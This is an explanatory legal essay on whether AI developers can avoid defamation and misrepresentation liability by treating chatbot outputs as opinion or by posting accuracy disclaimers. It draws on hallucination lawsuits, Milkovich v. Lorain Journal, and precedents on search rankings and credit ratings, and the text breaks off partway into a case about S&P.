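# Can AI developers disclaim model outputs as mere opinion and escape liability?

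## What a developer would have to disclaim, and to whom

AI chatbots and search summaries sometimes make up false statements and present them as true, which engineers call hallucinating. When a false statement damages a person's reputation, savings or health, that person may sue the developer (the company that built the model) or the deployer (the company that offers it to users in a product), and often one company is both. The company may reply that the output was only an opinion, or that it had warned users not to trust it. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, defended themselves in much the same way for decades. They won for a long time, lost after the financial crisis of 2008, and then Congress tried to abolish the defence. Courts are still deciding how far AI companies can use it.

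In December 2025 Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, learned that Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, had called him a sex offender. The broadcaster CKOM reported that he found out when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled one of his concerts. He sued for $1.5 million in Ontario the following February, alleging that Google had falsely said he was convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm. He dropped the suit on July 29, 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026), so it will produce no judgment.

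### Opinion, warning and free speech

Had the suit gone on, Google could have replied in three ways that people often run together.

It could have raised the opinion defence, which holds that a statement creates no liability if it expresses a judgment rather than a fact that could be proved false. In MacIsaac's case this looks hopeless at first, because whether a man has a conviction is a matter of fact. A developer therefore needs a broader version, on which nothing a model writes counts as a statement of fact. OpenAI tried one when the radio host Mark Walters sued it over a made-up embezzlement story. According to the research project Knowing Machines, OpenAI suggested that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions. But readers see a sentence about a person, not the probabilities behind it, and American courts ask whether a reasonable person, reading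 it in context, would take it as stating actual facts (the reasonable-reader test). For the same reason a speaker gains little by adding "in my opinion", as the Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*.

An accuracy warning, by contrast, is a notice that outputs may be wrong and that users should check them. It fits poorly with the opinion defence, because only a factual claim can be mistaken in the way the notice describes. Google has nonetheless used both together. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google answered that the summaries were not statements of fact and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The two positions can be consistent, because if the notice leads a reasonable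 reader to treat the summary as a starting point for research, as Google described it, then perhaps nobody has asserted anything. But the warning is then evidence for the opinion defence, and the defence depends on whether readers saw the notice, which the two sides in Keene's case dispute.

The remaining reply is that the First Amendment protects the output as speech. Peter Henderson, a lawyer and computer scientist, summarised the argument in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). A company may be channelling its own speech through the model, and users have a right to receive information whoever the speaker is. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that much AI output is speech but notes that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over a demonstrably false and harmful statement about a real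 person. So even in an American court, this argument alone would have done little to protect Google from MacIsaac's claim, though it is much stronger when a user sues over bad advice.

Online platforms have another defense, which AI developers have mostly not used. Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that this probably does not protect text a model composes, because that text is at least partly the company's own work. Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the contrary view that Section 230 could apply, because a chatbot writes only when a user prompts it and draws on other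 people's data, much like the autocomplete suggestions that two trial courts have held immune.

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to give Meta Section 230 immunity for AI-generated ad copy in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors who had fallen for fraudulent ads. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write some of the copy. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Seeborg cites a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad about 10% weekly returns and got back sales language the journalist had not written. He held that Meta had created that language. He dismissed the case in June because federal securities law displaced the investors' state claims, as Eric Goldman's blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports. *Bouck* is therefore one trial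 judge's reading of a complaint, and it concerned ads. But defendants seem to have reached a similar conclusion about Section 230. OpenAI did not invoke it against Walters, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) made the same observation about the chatbot company Character.AI.

### The claims

Which of these replies is any use depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

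MacIsaac's claim was for defamation. In the United States, the plaintiff must generally show a false and defamatory statement of fact about them, publication, fault, and harm to their reputation, though courts often presume harm when the accusation is as grave as a serious crime. Publication means only that the statement reached someone other than its subject, which matters for people who look themselves up. *AI hallucinations*, from the privacy group noyb, describes how ChatGPT told the Norwegian user Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. If nobody else had seen that answer, he would have had no defamation claim in an American court. noyb relied on European data protection law instead.

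Fault has two levels. A private person must prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care over the truth. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which despite its name has nothing to do with spite. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court laid down this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, after an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in an advertisement. As Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, explains, the Court reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate, and that fear of ruinous damages would silence true speech along with false. (Canada's Supreme Court declined to adopt the rule in 1995, so MacIsaac would not have faced it.)

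Actual malice is hard to apply to a chatbot. Nobody at the company reads a given sentence before the user does, so nobody there can know at that point that it is false. Public figures therefore rely on showing that the company was later told about the falsehood. Keene, who must prove actual malice, alleges that Google privately apologised to him for the false summaries and then kept publishing more into September 2026. If he can prove that, his case no longer depends on what Google knew when the first summary appeared.

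To sue for negligent misrepresentation, a plaintiff must have received false information, justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result, and must show that the supplier of the information was careless. Most American courts also require that the supplier gave the information in the course of its business, to guide a limited group of people that includes the plaintiff. A user might try this claim after a chatbot wrongly says that a customer is solvent and the user ships goods that are never paid for. MacIsaac could not have brought it, because he knew at once that the summary was false and did not rely on it.

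Fraud also requires justifiable reliance and a loss, but the defendant must have made the false statement knowingly or recklessly, intending the plaintiff to act on it. That would probably be hard to prove about a single hallucination. It would be easier to prove if executives advertised a level of accuracy that they knew the model lacked. But the knowledge requirement may protect developers less than it seems to. In *Bouck* the investors also accused Meta of aiding the scammers' fraud, and Meta answered that it relied heavily on automated systems to review ads. Seeborg found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to have software review the ads first and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. Goldman's blog calls the reasoning superficial because it skips the question of when a machine can be said to know something. That question will arise wherever a plaintiff has to prove a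 state of mind.

Physical injury can lead to claims for negligence and product liability. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, regardless of fault. The best precedent for the free speech reply is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, would extend *Winter* to general information from chatbots, arguing that developers who faced broad liability would close off whole subjects to their users.

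The obvious objection to comparing a chatbot to a book is that a book does not respond to its reader. Tone acknowledges that a chatbot engages one person in an extended exchange and gives guidance well beyond static text. It proposes a second comparison, to advice from a stranger, for which courts have also refused to impose a duty. Plaintiffs say that both comparisons fail when a chatbot coaches a particular, vulnerable user through something dangerous. Other plaintiffs sue over the product's design and try to keep its words out of the case. Lyons thinks that recasting the claim this way should fail when all the harm comes from the words. Courts have many opportunities to test the argument, since plaintiffs have brought nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, by the count of one tracker that Tone cites.

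### What a disclaimer can do

In 2023, Google displayed this notice under the prompt box of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini: "Bard may display inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views." With this notice, Google both warned users about accuracy and disowned the content. The AI Overviews notice that Google cited against Keene is only an accuracy warning. Google didn't tell users in either notice that they were reading an opinion.

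A company can hope to get three kinds of protection from a disclaimer, usually backed by longer terms of use. The most complete is a waiver, in which the user gives up the right to sue or agrees to a cap on damages or to private arbitration. Courts commonly refuse to enforce waivers that cover fraud or deliberate harm, but a term that only moves the dispute out of court can be effective. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the court sent him to arbitration and put the case on hold. In October 2025 the docket still did not show whether the arbitration was over.

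A waiver binds only the people who agreed to it. The person who typed the query may have accepted Google's terms, but that could not waive MacIsaac's rights. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that users cannot waive the rights of third parties whom an output libels. Battle's case is probably an exception, since a court can order arbitration only where it finds an agreement between the two sides. Such exceptions may become common as more people open accounts with the large AI companies, because the person libeled in one user's conversation is often a customer too.

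A warning can also make reliance unreasonable. This matters for negligent misrepresentation and fraud, where the plaintiff must have been justified in believing what they read. A user who saw "check important facts" and checked nothing would have trouble showing that. Defamation has no such requirement. The plaintiff never believed the statement, and what matters is how other people understood it. Volokh thinks that a warning gives very little protection against a defamation claim. A newspaper that reported a named man to be a child molester, "though be warned that this might be inaccurate", would still be liable. Under the standard American summary of tort law, so would someone who repeated a libel while saying that they did not believe it. Volokh accepts that a label such as fiction or parody may work, because the reader is then given no factual claim. But AI companies advertise their chatbots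 as generally reliable, while admitting to occasional error.

The Georgia court that heard *Walters v. OpenAI* was more receptive, and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 partly because of its warnings. But the facts were unusual, because the only person who received the false story was a journalist who doubted it from the start and disproved it within 90 minutes. The people who cancelled MacIsaac's concert, by contrast, plainly took the summary seriously.

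Finally, a warning can serve as evidence that the company took care. This matters most when the plaintiff is a stranger to the company, because it does not depend on anyone's consent. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings, together with its work on reducing hallucinations, as reasons why no jury could find actual malice. So a person who has waived nothing may still lose because of a notice they never saw. Whether that is fair seems to depend on whether readers heed the notice. If they do, it helps the person the false statement is about. If they ignore it, and the company knows that they do, it is hard to see what care the company has taken. A plaintiff could also argue that a company which tells every user to expect errors plainly foresaw them. That argument helps more with negligence than with actual malice, because knowing that some outputs are false is not the same as knowing that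 a particular one is.

### Why credit ratings are the closest precedent

Most of the law above developed around newspapers and books, whose publishers can read each sentence before it goes out. A rating agency such as Moody's, S&P or Fitch is closer to an AI developer. It uses a model to produce ratings from data about borrowers and securities, and sells them in very large numbers with a notice that they are opinions and that investors should do their own research. Investors rely on the ratings anyway, which is why anyone pays for them. AI companies are in the same position when they advertise a chatbot's reliability and print a warning underneath.

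The comparison with rating agencies has limits, and they mostly hurt the developer. A rating is a forecast, and a default does not prove a top grade false, because unlikely things happen. The agencies could therefore naturally call their ratings opinions. By contrast, anyone with access to the court records could have checked MacIsaac's supposed convictions on the day the summary appeared. Analysts at an agency also settle each rating before it goes out, whereas nobody approves a chatbot's answer. The analogy is strongest when a user asks a model for an assessment, such as whether a company looks sound or a contract looks risky. In those cases, a developer could borrow the agencies' argument almost unchanged.

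## Milkovich v. Lorain Journal: why saying "in my opinion" is not enough

Whether a developer can treat an output as opinion depends mostly on a case about a high school wrestling coach. In 1974 Michael Milkovich's team from Maple Heights, Ohio, got into a brawl that injured several people at a home match against Mentor High School. The state's high school athletic association held a hearing, put the team on probation and barred it from the 1975 state tournament. Parents and wrestlers then sued the association. Milkovich and the school superintendent, Don Scott, testified in court, and the judge overturned the punishment because the association had denied the team due process.

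The next day a local newspaper, the News-Herald, ran a column by Theodore Diadiun under the headline "Maple beat the law with the 'big lie'". His photograph and the words "TD Says" appeared below the headline. Diadiun had watched the match and attended the association's hearing, but nothing in the column suggested that he had been in court. He wrote that anyone who had seen the match knew "in his heart" that Milkovich and Scott had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for libel because the column in effect accused him of perjury.

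The newspaper replied that the column was opinion. In 1984 the Ohio Supreme Court held that Diadiun had made factual assertions, but two years later, in a separate suit by Scott over the same column, it held the opposite. It accepted that the words looked factual but thought the context mattered more. In its view, the caption "TD Says" would make clear to "even the most gullible reader" that the column was opinion, and people expect exaggeration on a sports page. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it relies on a website notice to show that its model's outputs are opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Ohio court's second view by seven votes to two in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990).

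### How opinion became a defence

For most of its history, American defamation law allowed people to be held liable for publishing sufficiently damaging opinions, although a privilege called fair comment covered honest opinions on matters of public interest if they rested on true facts. In 1974, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Supreme Court remarked that "there is no such thing as a false idea". The Court wrote that an opinion, however harmful it may seem, should be corrected by other ideas rather than by judges and juries. It added that false statements of fact have no constitutional value.

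*Gertz* was not about the difference between fact and opinion. But lower courts took the remark to mean that the First Amendment fully protected anything they could classify as opinion, so they needed a way to classify statements. The D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984) supplied an influential one. Bertell Ollman, a Marxist professor of politics, was in line to head a department at the University of Maryland when the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak quoted an unnamed political scientist as saying that he had "no status within the profession". Judge Starr, writing for a divided court, weighed four factors:

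- whether the words have a precise and commonly understood meaning
- whether anyone could verify the statement
- what the surrounding text leads a reader to expect
- what kind of publication it appears in

Starr decided the remark was opinion, in large part because it appeared on an op-ed page, where readers expect polemic. He noted that the same sentence would be "quite another matter" in an academic publication that set out to rate scholars' standing. That reasoning makes the opinion defense harder to use for anyone who publishes scores of people.

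Starr also thought hedges such as "I think" could matter, since readers tend to discount what follows them, and a rule that ignored them might discourage journalists from raising questions they could not yet answer. But he wrote that when a statement accuses someone of a crime, cautionary language is "by and large unavailing".

### What the Supreme Court refused and what it kept

The newspaper in *Milkovich* wanted the Court to make this kind of distinction between fact and opinion a constitutional requirement, so that only statements of fact could be grounds for a defamation suit. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, refused. He read "opinion" in the *Gertz* passage to mean "idea". In his view, the passage restated the old argument for free trade in ideas and did not exempt whatever a speaker calls an opinion.

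His other reason was that opinions often carry facts with them. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know something that shows Jones lied, and the sentence can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Spelling out the reasons doesn't always help either, because the statement may still imply a falsehood if those reasons are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker has assessed them badly. (The Court later took a related view of opinions in securities documents, in *Omnicare*.)

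Rehnquist thought existing doctrines left enough room for debate, and two of them matter most in AI cases. One is that the plaintiff must be able to prove the statement false. "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar" can be proved false, but no evidence could settle whether the mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin". The other, the reasonable-reader test, protects statements that no reasonable reader would take literally. The Court had used it to protect a newspaper that reported people calling a developer's negotiating position "blackmail", a union that called strikebreakers traitors, and a magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell.

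Diadiun's column failed both tests because he had not written loosely or figuratively, and a court could check the accusation by comparing what Milkovich told the association with what he told the judge. The column's caption and its placement on the sports page did not change either conclusion.

The requirement of provable falsity came from a case about a newspaper, and the Court declined to decide whether it also covers defendants outside the media. An AI developer relying on the requirement would have to argue either that it is part of the media or that the distinction between media and other defendants makes no sense. Justice Brennan took the second view in dissent, reasoning that the value of speech does not depend on who is speaking. The Court made no such reservation for the reasonable-reader test.

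Brennan agreed with the majority on nearly all of the law but disagreed about how it applied to the column. He thought Diadiun had shown readers exactly where his knowledge stopped. Diadiun described the match and the first hearing from his own observation, then wrote that the two men "apparently" had their story polished by the time they reached court. Brennan thought readers would clearly recognise from that word that Diadiun was guessing. The disagreement is therefore about how much effect a hedge within the text has. The majority opinion does not discuss "apparently", and it would be hard to argue from it that a general notice elsewhere on the page has more effect.

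*Demystifying the Law on Opinion*, by the media lawyers Counts and Argentieri, argues that *Milkovich* did not fundamentally change the law, because the central question is still whether a reasonable reader would take the statement to imply a defamatory fact. That seems right about the question, but the Supreme Court reached a different result on a column that Ohio's court had protected, because it would not let the column's setting override its plain words.

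### Opinions that imply undisclosed facts

Rehnquist's point about John Jones was close to a rule that many courts already used, from Section 566 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. Under that section, an opinion is actionable only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts as its basis. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Myers v. Boston Magazine Co* (1980) illustrates the rule. If I write only that a person is an alcoholic, I may well have committed libel, because readers will assume that I know something. If I write that I saw the person drink a martini at lunch and conclude that they are an alcoholic, I am probably safe, because readers have the same facts I have and can see that the conclusion is silly.

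*Myers* was about a magazine's list of the best and worst in Boston sports, which named Jimmy Myers the worst announcer and joked that he was enrolled in a course for remedial speaking. The court treated this as opinion, partly because viewers could watch Myers on television and judge for themselves. A person who asks a chatbot about a stranger usually has no independent knowledge to check the answer against.

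The rule seems to give developers a reason to have the model show its evidence, but this helps only if the evidence is real. A model that hallucinates may invent the supporting facts, such as the martini, as well as the conclusion. Brennan himself accepted that a plaintiff can sue over a false and defamatory premise even where the conclusion drawn from it is protected, so a chatbot's explanation may increase the developer's risk of liability.

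Arguing that a model holds no opinions would not help the developer. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, because the speaker may not think so or because Jones may not have lied. Defamation ordinarily depends on whether Jones lied, which a court can decide without deciding whether a model thinks anything. The speaker's state of mind does matter when the plaintiff has to prove actual malice.

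### Scores and rankings

Developers have better precedents when the output is a score or a ranking. The earliest involving an algorithm is *Search King v. Google*. Search King brokered advertising on websites that ranked highly in Google, and Google responded by lowering the PageRank, its score for a web page's importance, of Search King's own sites. Search King sued for interference with its customer contracts, not for defamation. In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the scores. It reasoned that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, that other search engines use other methods and reach other opinions, and that a statement of relative significance is inherently subjective. The court reached this conclusion even though Google admitted that it had deliberately departed from its normal algorithm's results, as Samson recounts in *Search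 King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*. The court dismissed the case that May, calling the rankings "constitutionally protected opinions" (quoted in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*). The decision was in line with *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's*, in which a federal appeals court had protected a published bond rating.

Search King's lawyer raised an objection that applies to almost any AI output. In a comment reproduced in CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003), he wrote that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and asked, "how does one 'invent' an opinion?" CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, saw no contradiction. That seems correct, since people choose what an algorithm counts and how much weight each thing gets, and those choices can be matters of judgment even if the arithmetic is not. Another website, KinderStart,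 also alleged that PageRank was a mathematical product and not mere opinion. A federal judge in California dismissed its case in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (2007).

A company's stated reason for a ranking is easier to challenge in court than the ranking itself. When Google removed the websites of a company called e-ventures from its results, it said that they had broken its policies. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right To Drop A* (2016) reports that the judge accepted that the First Amendment might protect Google's rankings, but held that this explanation could be proved true or false, and let the claim go ahead. Google eventually won, partly because the sites had violated its guidelines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam*. The judge also compared Google's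 choices about results to a newspaper editor's choices about the front page. Chatbots constantly give reasons, so they produce many more statements like the one e-ventures could sue over.

The Eighth Circuit's *Aviation Charter, Inc. v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005) involved ratings closer to those of a model that scores people or companies from records. Aviation Research Group, known as ARGUS, sold safety ratings of charter airlines. In 2001 it gave Aviation Charter its lowest grade, "Does Not Qualify". The next year one of the airline's planes crashed, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others. A Minneapolis newspaper reported the grade, and Aviation Charter sued ARGUS.

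The court held that nobody could prove ARGUS's rating true or false, even though it amounted to a claim that the airline had a poor safety record for its size and ARGUS built it largely from government databases. ARGUS's analysts scored each incident from 1 to 10, could depart from the computer's score, and gave more weight to the most recent three years. In the court's view, ARGUS had chosen which data to prioritise and had defined "safety" by its own method, so the rating was a subjective reading of objective facts.

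The airline did find an error. The newspaper had reported 15 "enforcement actions" against the airline and related companies and pilots, but nearly all of those listed in ARGUS's report were milder administrative actions. The court assumed that the term came from ARGUS and agreed that it was false. The claim still failed because the article's next sentence explained that most of the matters were minor and that none had led to a fine, and because the court thought that more striking details, such as the pilot's fraud conviction, overshadowed any harm from the wrong term. The court examined the factual statement separately from the rating, and the rating's subjective nature did not protect the statement.

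ARGUS's reports also carried a disclaimer much like those under chatbots. In it, ARGUS did not promise that the data was free of errors and encouraged users to verify it with official sources. The Eighth Circuit quoted the disclaimer when describing the facts but did not rely on it, and ruled for ARGUS because of the nature of the rating itself.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Seaton v. TripAdvisor LLC* (2013), Kenneth Seaton, owner of the Grand Resort in Pigeon Forge, Tennessee, sued after TripAdvisor placed the hotel first on its list of the "2011 Dirtiest Hotels". The court held that "dirtiest" was exaggeration and that the presentation made this obvious. TripAdvisor attributed the list to its travellers and illustrated it with remarks such as "Camp out on the beach instead." Seaton pointed out that TripAdvisor advertised "the World's Most Trusted Travel Advice", but the court read this as a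 claim to pass on travellers' opinions faithfully. A chatbot developer could not make that argument as easily, because a model that composes an assessment may not be passing on anyone's opinion.

Seaton also argued that the method was flawed because the order of the hotels did not match their shares of negative reviews. The court held that if the weighing is subjective, a bad method does not turn the result into a false statement of fact. It left open whether TripAdvisor had misreported its own survey or relied on undisclosed facts, because Seaton had raised those arguments too late.

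These cases do little to make scores more accurate, because they protect careless raters as much as careful ones, and a careful rater takes a risk by publishing the facts behind a grade. The Eighth Circuit suggested that a rating with no stated basis would probably have been harder to prove false. The Restatement points the other way, because a damaging judgment with no stated basis is the kind that implies hidden facts. Courts have not really reconciled the two positions. The conflict matters most when a score is about a person, because readers are more likely to assume that something in that person's past explains it.

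### Five chatbot outputs

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about Colin Marsh, an invented bookkeeper with a clean record who has never been under investigation.

The chatbot answers that Marsh has a 2019 conviction for embezzlement. The First Amendment does not protect this as opinion, because court records would disprove it and the sentence has only one natural meaning. The result could be different if the employer had asked for a short story about a crooked bookkeeper, because nobody would take the conviction as fact. OpenAI has argued that warnings can have a similar effect on all of a chatbot's output. *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (Calvert, 2025) describes the company's position in the Walters case, which was that the notices across its site meant no reasonable person could read the false story as stating facts. That is hard to accept when an employer has asked a factual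 question and received a direct answer.

Adding "In my opinion" to the start of the chatbot's sentence changes almost nothing. People do not hold opinions on whether a conviction exists, so a reader would probably ignore the prefix. "In my opinion, Marsh is an embezzler" is more natural, but it is Rehnquist's example with a different accusation, and it implies that the chatbot has found evidence. The developer would be in a much better position if the chatbot had written that it suspected Marsh because he bought a boat soon after money went missing from his firm, provided that both facts were true.

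If the chatbot instead gives Marsh a fraud risk score of 87 out of 100, the developer has a good defence. *Aviation Charter* suggests that a number produced by weighing many factors is a judgment, even if it is a bad one. But the defence depends on what the reader thinks the number means. If the developer explains that 87% of people with that score go on to commit fraud, it has made a statistical claim that data could disprove. If the chatbot adds that the score reflects two earlier convictions, Marsh can sue over that claim just as if the chatbot had made it alone. The chatbot may also have produced a plausible number without calculating anything, in which case a developer that presented it as the output of a risk model would have misdescribed its source. That resembles the claim about misreported surveys that the court left open in *Seaton*. The score is probably protected, but much less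 certainly than a credit rating, and Starr's remark about publications that rate scholars would help Marsh.

Suppose the employer then asks about lunch, and the chatbot ranks a nearby restaurant last of ten. This is the easiest case for the developer. Readers know that tastes differ, no evidence could establish the correct order, and it doesn't matter whether the model ranked the restaurants badly. Opinion protection would not cover an added sentence saying that health inspectors had closed the restaurant twice.

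Finally, the chatbot writes that "some sources suggest he was investigated" for embezzlement. This sounds more careful than the claim about a conviction, and a court following Brennan would give the hedge some weight. But whether he was investigated and whether sources reported it are both questions of fact. If there are no sources, the chatbot has made a false claim about them as well as about the investigation. Diadiun wrote "apparently" after describing what he had seen, whereas "some sources" implies that evidence exists without disclosing it, which is close to what the Restatement describes as implying undisclosed facts. The output is probably unprotected. It would be better for the chatbot to name and link to a real article so that the employer could judge it, although the developer might still be liable for repeating a false accusation.

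The same notice could appear under all of these answers, so it cannot help the employer distinguish the restaurant ranking, which is a matter of taste, from the conviction, which is a claim about court records. The "TD Says" caption was more specific, applying to a single column by a named writer, and it still failed. Courts therefore have to look at the particular sentence and the exchange that produced it. A label for one kind of output would probably help a developer more, such as a note beside a score with the factors behind it and a warning that another method would give a different number. The note would have to be true, but it would at least help the reader understand the score.

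## Jefferson County School District v. Moody's: a published rating is protected

The bookkeeper's fraud score resembles a credit rating, and courts have been considering rating agencies' claim that their ratings are opinion for much longer. The most familiar rating scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. Agencies base ratings on models and financial records, but also on their analysts' judgment of the business and its managers.

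S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines ratings as "opinions about credit risk". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees rating agencies, largely agrees. The SEC staff's *Updated Investor Bulletin* tells investors that ratings are subjective and that there is no agreed way to measure their accuracy.

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly on railroads, in manuals that investors bought. In the early 1970s, rating agencies began charging borrowers instead. A borrower wants a high grade and can take its business to another agency, so the agencies have a reason to be generous. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that critics blame this arrangement for the inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis, though others blame a widely shared belief that house prices would hold up.

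Regulators made ratings hard to ignore. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* traces this to 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, barred banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" graded as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators followed. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital securities brokers must hold, and counted only those from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The Southern District of New York (2012), a federal trial court, observed that a good rating brings a regulatory benefit as well as information, because the rules limit many institutions to securities with certain ratings. So a bank could be legally bound by a grade that the agency described as its opinion. According to the Mercatus Center, the agencies favour that word because it lets them claim the First Amendment protection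 of publishers when investors or borrowers sue.

### A comment in the middle of a bond sale

In 1993 the Jefferson County School District in Colorado refinanced some of its debt by issuing new bonds at lower interest rates. It had used Moody's before, but this time it hired two other agencies, so it paid Moody's nothing and sent it no current financial information. The bonds went on sale on October 20 and sold well at first.

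Less than two hours later, Moody's published a comment on its electronic service, Rating News. It wrote that nobody had asked it to rate the bonds but it would do so after the sale. It called the outlook on the district's debt "negative, reflecting the district's ongoing financial pressures", and attributed the pressures "in part" to the state's past underfunding of schools and to Amendment 1, a recent change to the Colorado constitution that required voters to approve certain tax increases. A Dow Jones news service repeated the negative outlook within minutes. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate to complete the sale. The district put its net loss at $769,000.

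The district alleged that Moody's was retaliating for the lost work and had relied on financial information more than a year old. Moody's, which had rated the district's older bonds, said it owed the people who held them an analysis, according to Education Week (1996). A federal judge dismissed the case in May 1996, and no court ever decided who was right. Moody's president, William Dwyer, welcomed the dismissal, saying, "Our livelihood depends upon such [First Amendment] protection".

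The district appealed, and in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999), the Tenth Circuit ruled for Moody's even though it assumed that everything the district alleged was true.

### Why nobody could prove the comment false

The district's main claim was for injurious falsehood, which covers false statements that damage someone's financial interests. The Tenth Circuit applied the requirement of provable falsity from *Milkovich*, so the district had to find something in the comment that evidence could disprove. This was difficult because the district accepted that the two causes Moody's named were real. It argued instead that the words "due in part" implied that other pressures existed, and that Moody's had current information showing the district was not creditworthy.

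The court replied that "not creditworthy" is no more specific than "negative outlook". One analyst may worry about a limit on taxes while another is encouraged by rising property values, and they can disagree about the same district without either having a fact wrong. Moody's and S&P had disagreed in this way in January 1990, when Moody's lowered its rating of RJR Nabisco's debt and S&P reaffirmed a higher one (Husisian, 1990, *What Standard of Care Should Govern the World's Shortest Editorials?*). The bonds still lost twenty percent, so a rating can cause large losses even when nobody can prove it false.

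"Ongoing financial pressures" was vaguer still, because inflation, labour costs, court decisions and property values could all count. To win, the district would have had to name a particular pressure, show that a reasonable reader would have taken Moody's to mean it, and prove the claim false. The complaint about old information failed for a similar reason, because the district did not say that Moody's was out of date about Amendment 1 or school funding, or specify any other outdated information.

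The judges limited this protection. They wrote that the same phrases might lose it if Moody's attached specific factual claims to them, and that calling the comment an opinion was not enough. Moody's sells its opinions much as a lawyer sells an opinion on who owns a piece of land, and in its own brief it had referred to their "proven objectivity". If such an opinion had "materially false components", the label would not protect the agency. As with ARGUS's ratings, though, an agency was safest if it stated few facts.

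### Bad motives

The district also sued for interference with its contracts and business relations, and tried to add a claim that Moody's was abusing a monopoly. The district argued that Moody's timed bad ratings to punish borrowers who hired its rivals, and that these claims therefore concerned conduct and not speech.

The court held that choosing when to publish a protected opinion is not separate conduct that tort law can punish. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision about the Jerry Falwell parody, in which the Court had said that hatred or ill will does not strip a speaker of protection. Otherwise, protection would depend on what a jury thought of the publisher's reasons. The antitrust claim also failed, because the district alleged no wrong beyond the publication itself. In the precedents it cited, speech had supported some other restraint on trade, such as engineers refusing to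 compete on price.

If the allegations were true, an agency could punish a borrower for hiring a competitor as long as it published only judgments and accurate facts. That is uncomfortable for an industry that markets itself as independent. But the opposite rule would also have been bad, because any borrower with a poor rating could allege a bad motive and put the agency through years of litigation.

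In a footnote, the court quoted Husisian's argument that negligent misrepresentation should not apply to rating agencies either. He thought fear of liability would reduce the flow of financial information, and that society should rely on the market and competition to keep agencies careful. The court did not have to decide whether he was right. His argument seems weaker for ratings than for newspapers, because regulations steered investors towards a few approved firms. The three largest still held 94% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). The SEC also cannot make up for weak competition by correcting bad ratings, because the law bars it from regulating their substance or methods.

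### Readers who lose money

In *First Equity Corporation of Florida v. Standard & Poor's Corporation* (1989), ten years before *Jefferson County*, the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, protected S&P from liability to its readers for reasons unrelated to opinion. The case concerned Corporation Records, a loose-leaf guide in which S&P summarised the finances of many companies for more than 7,500 subscribers. One entry described notes issued by the airline Pan Am that holders could exchange for shares.

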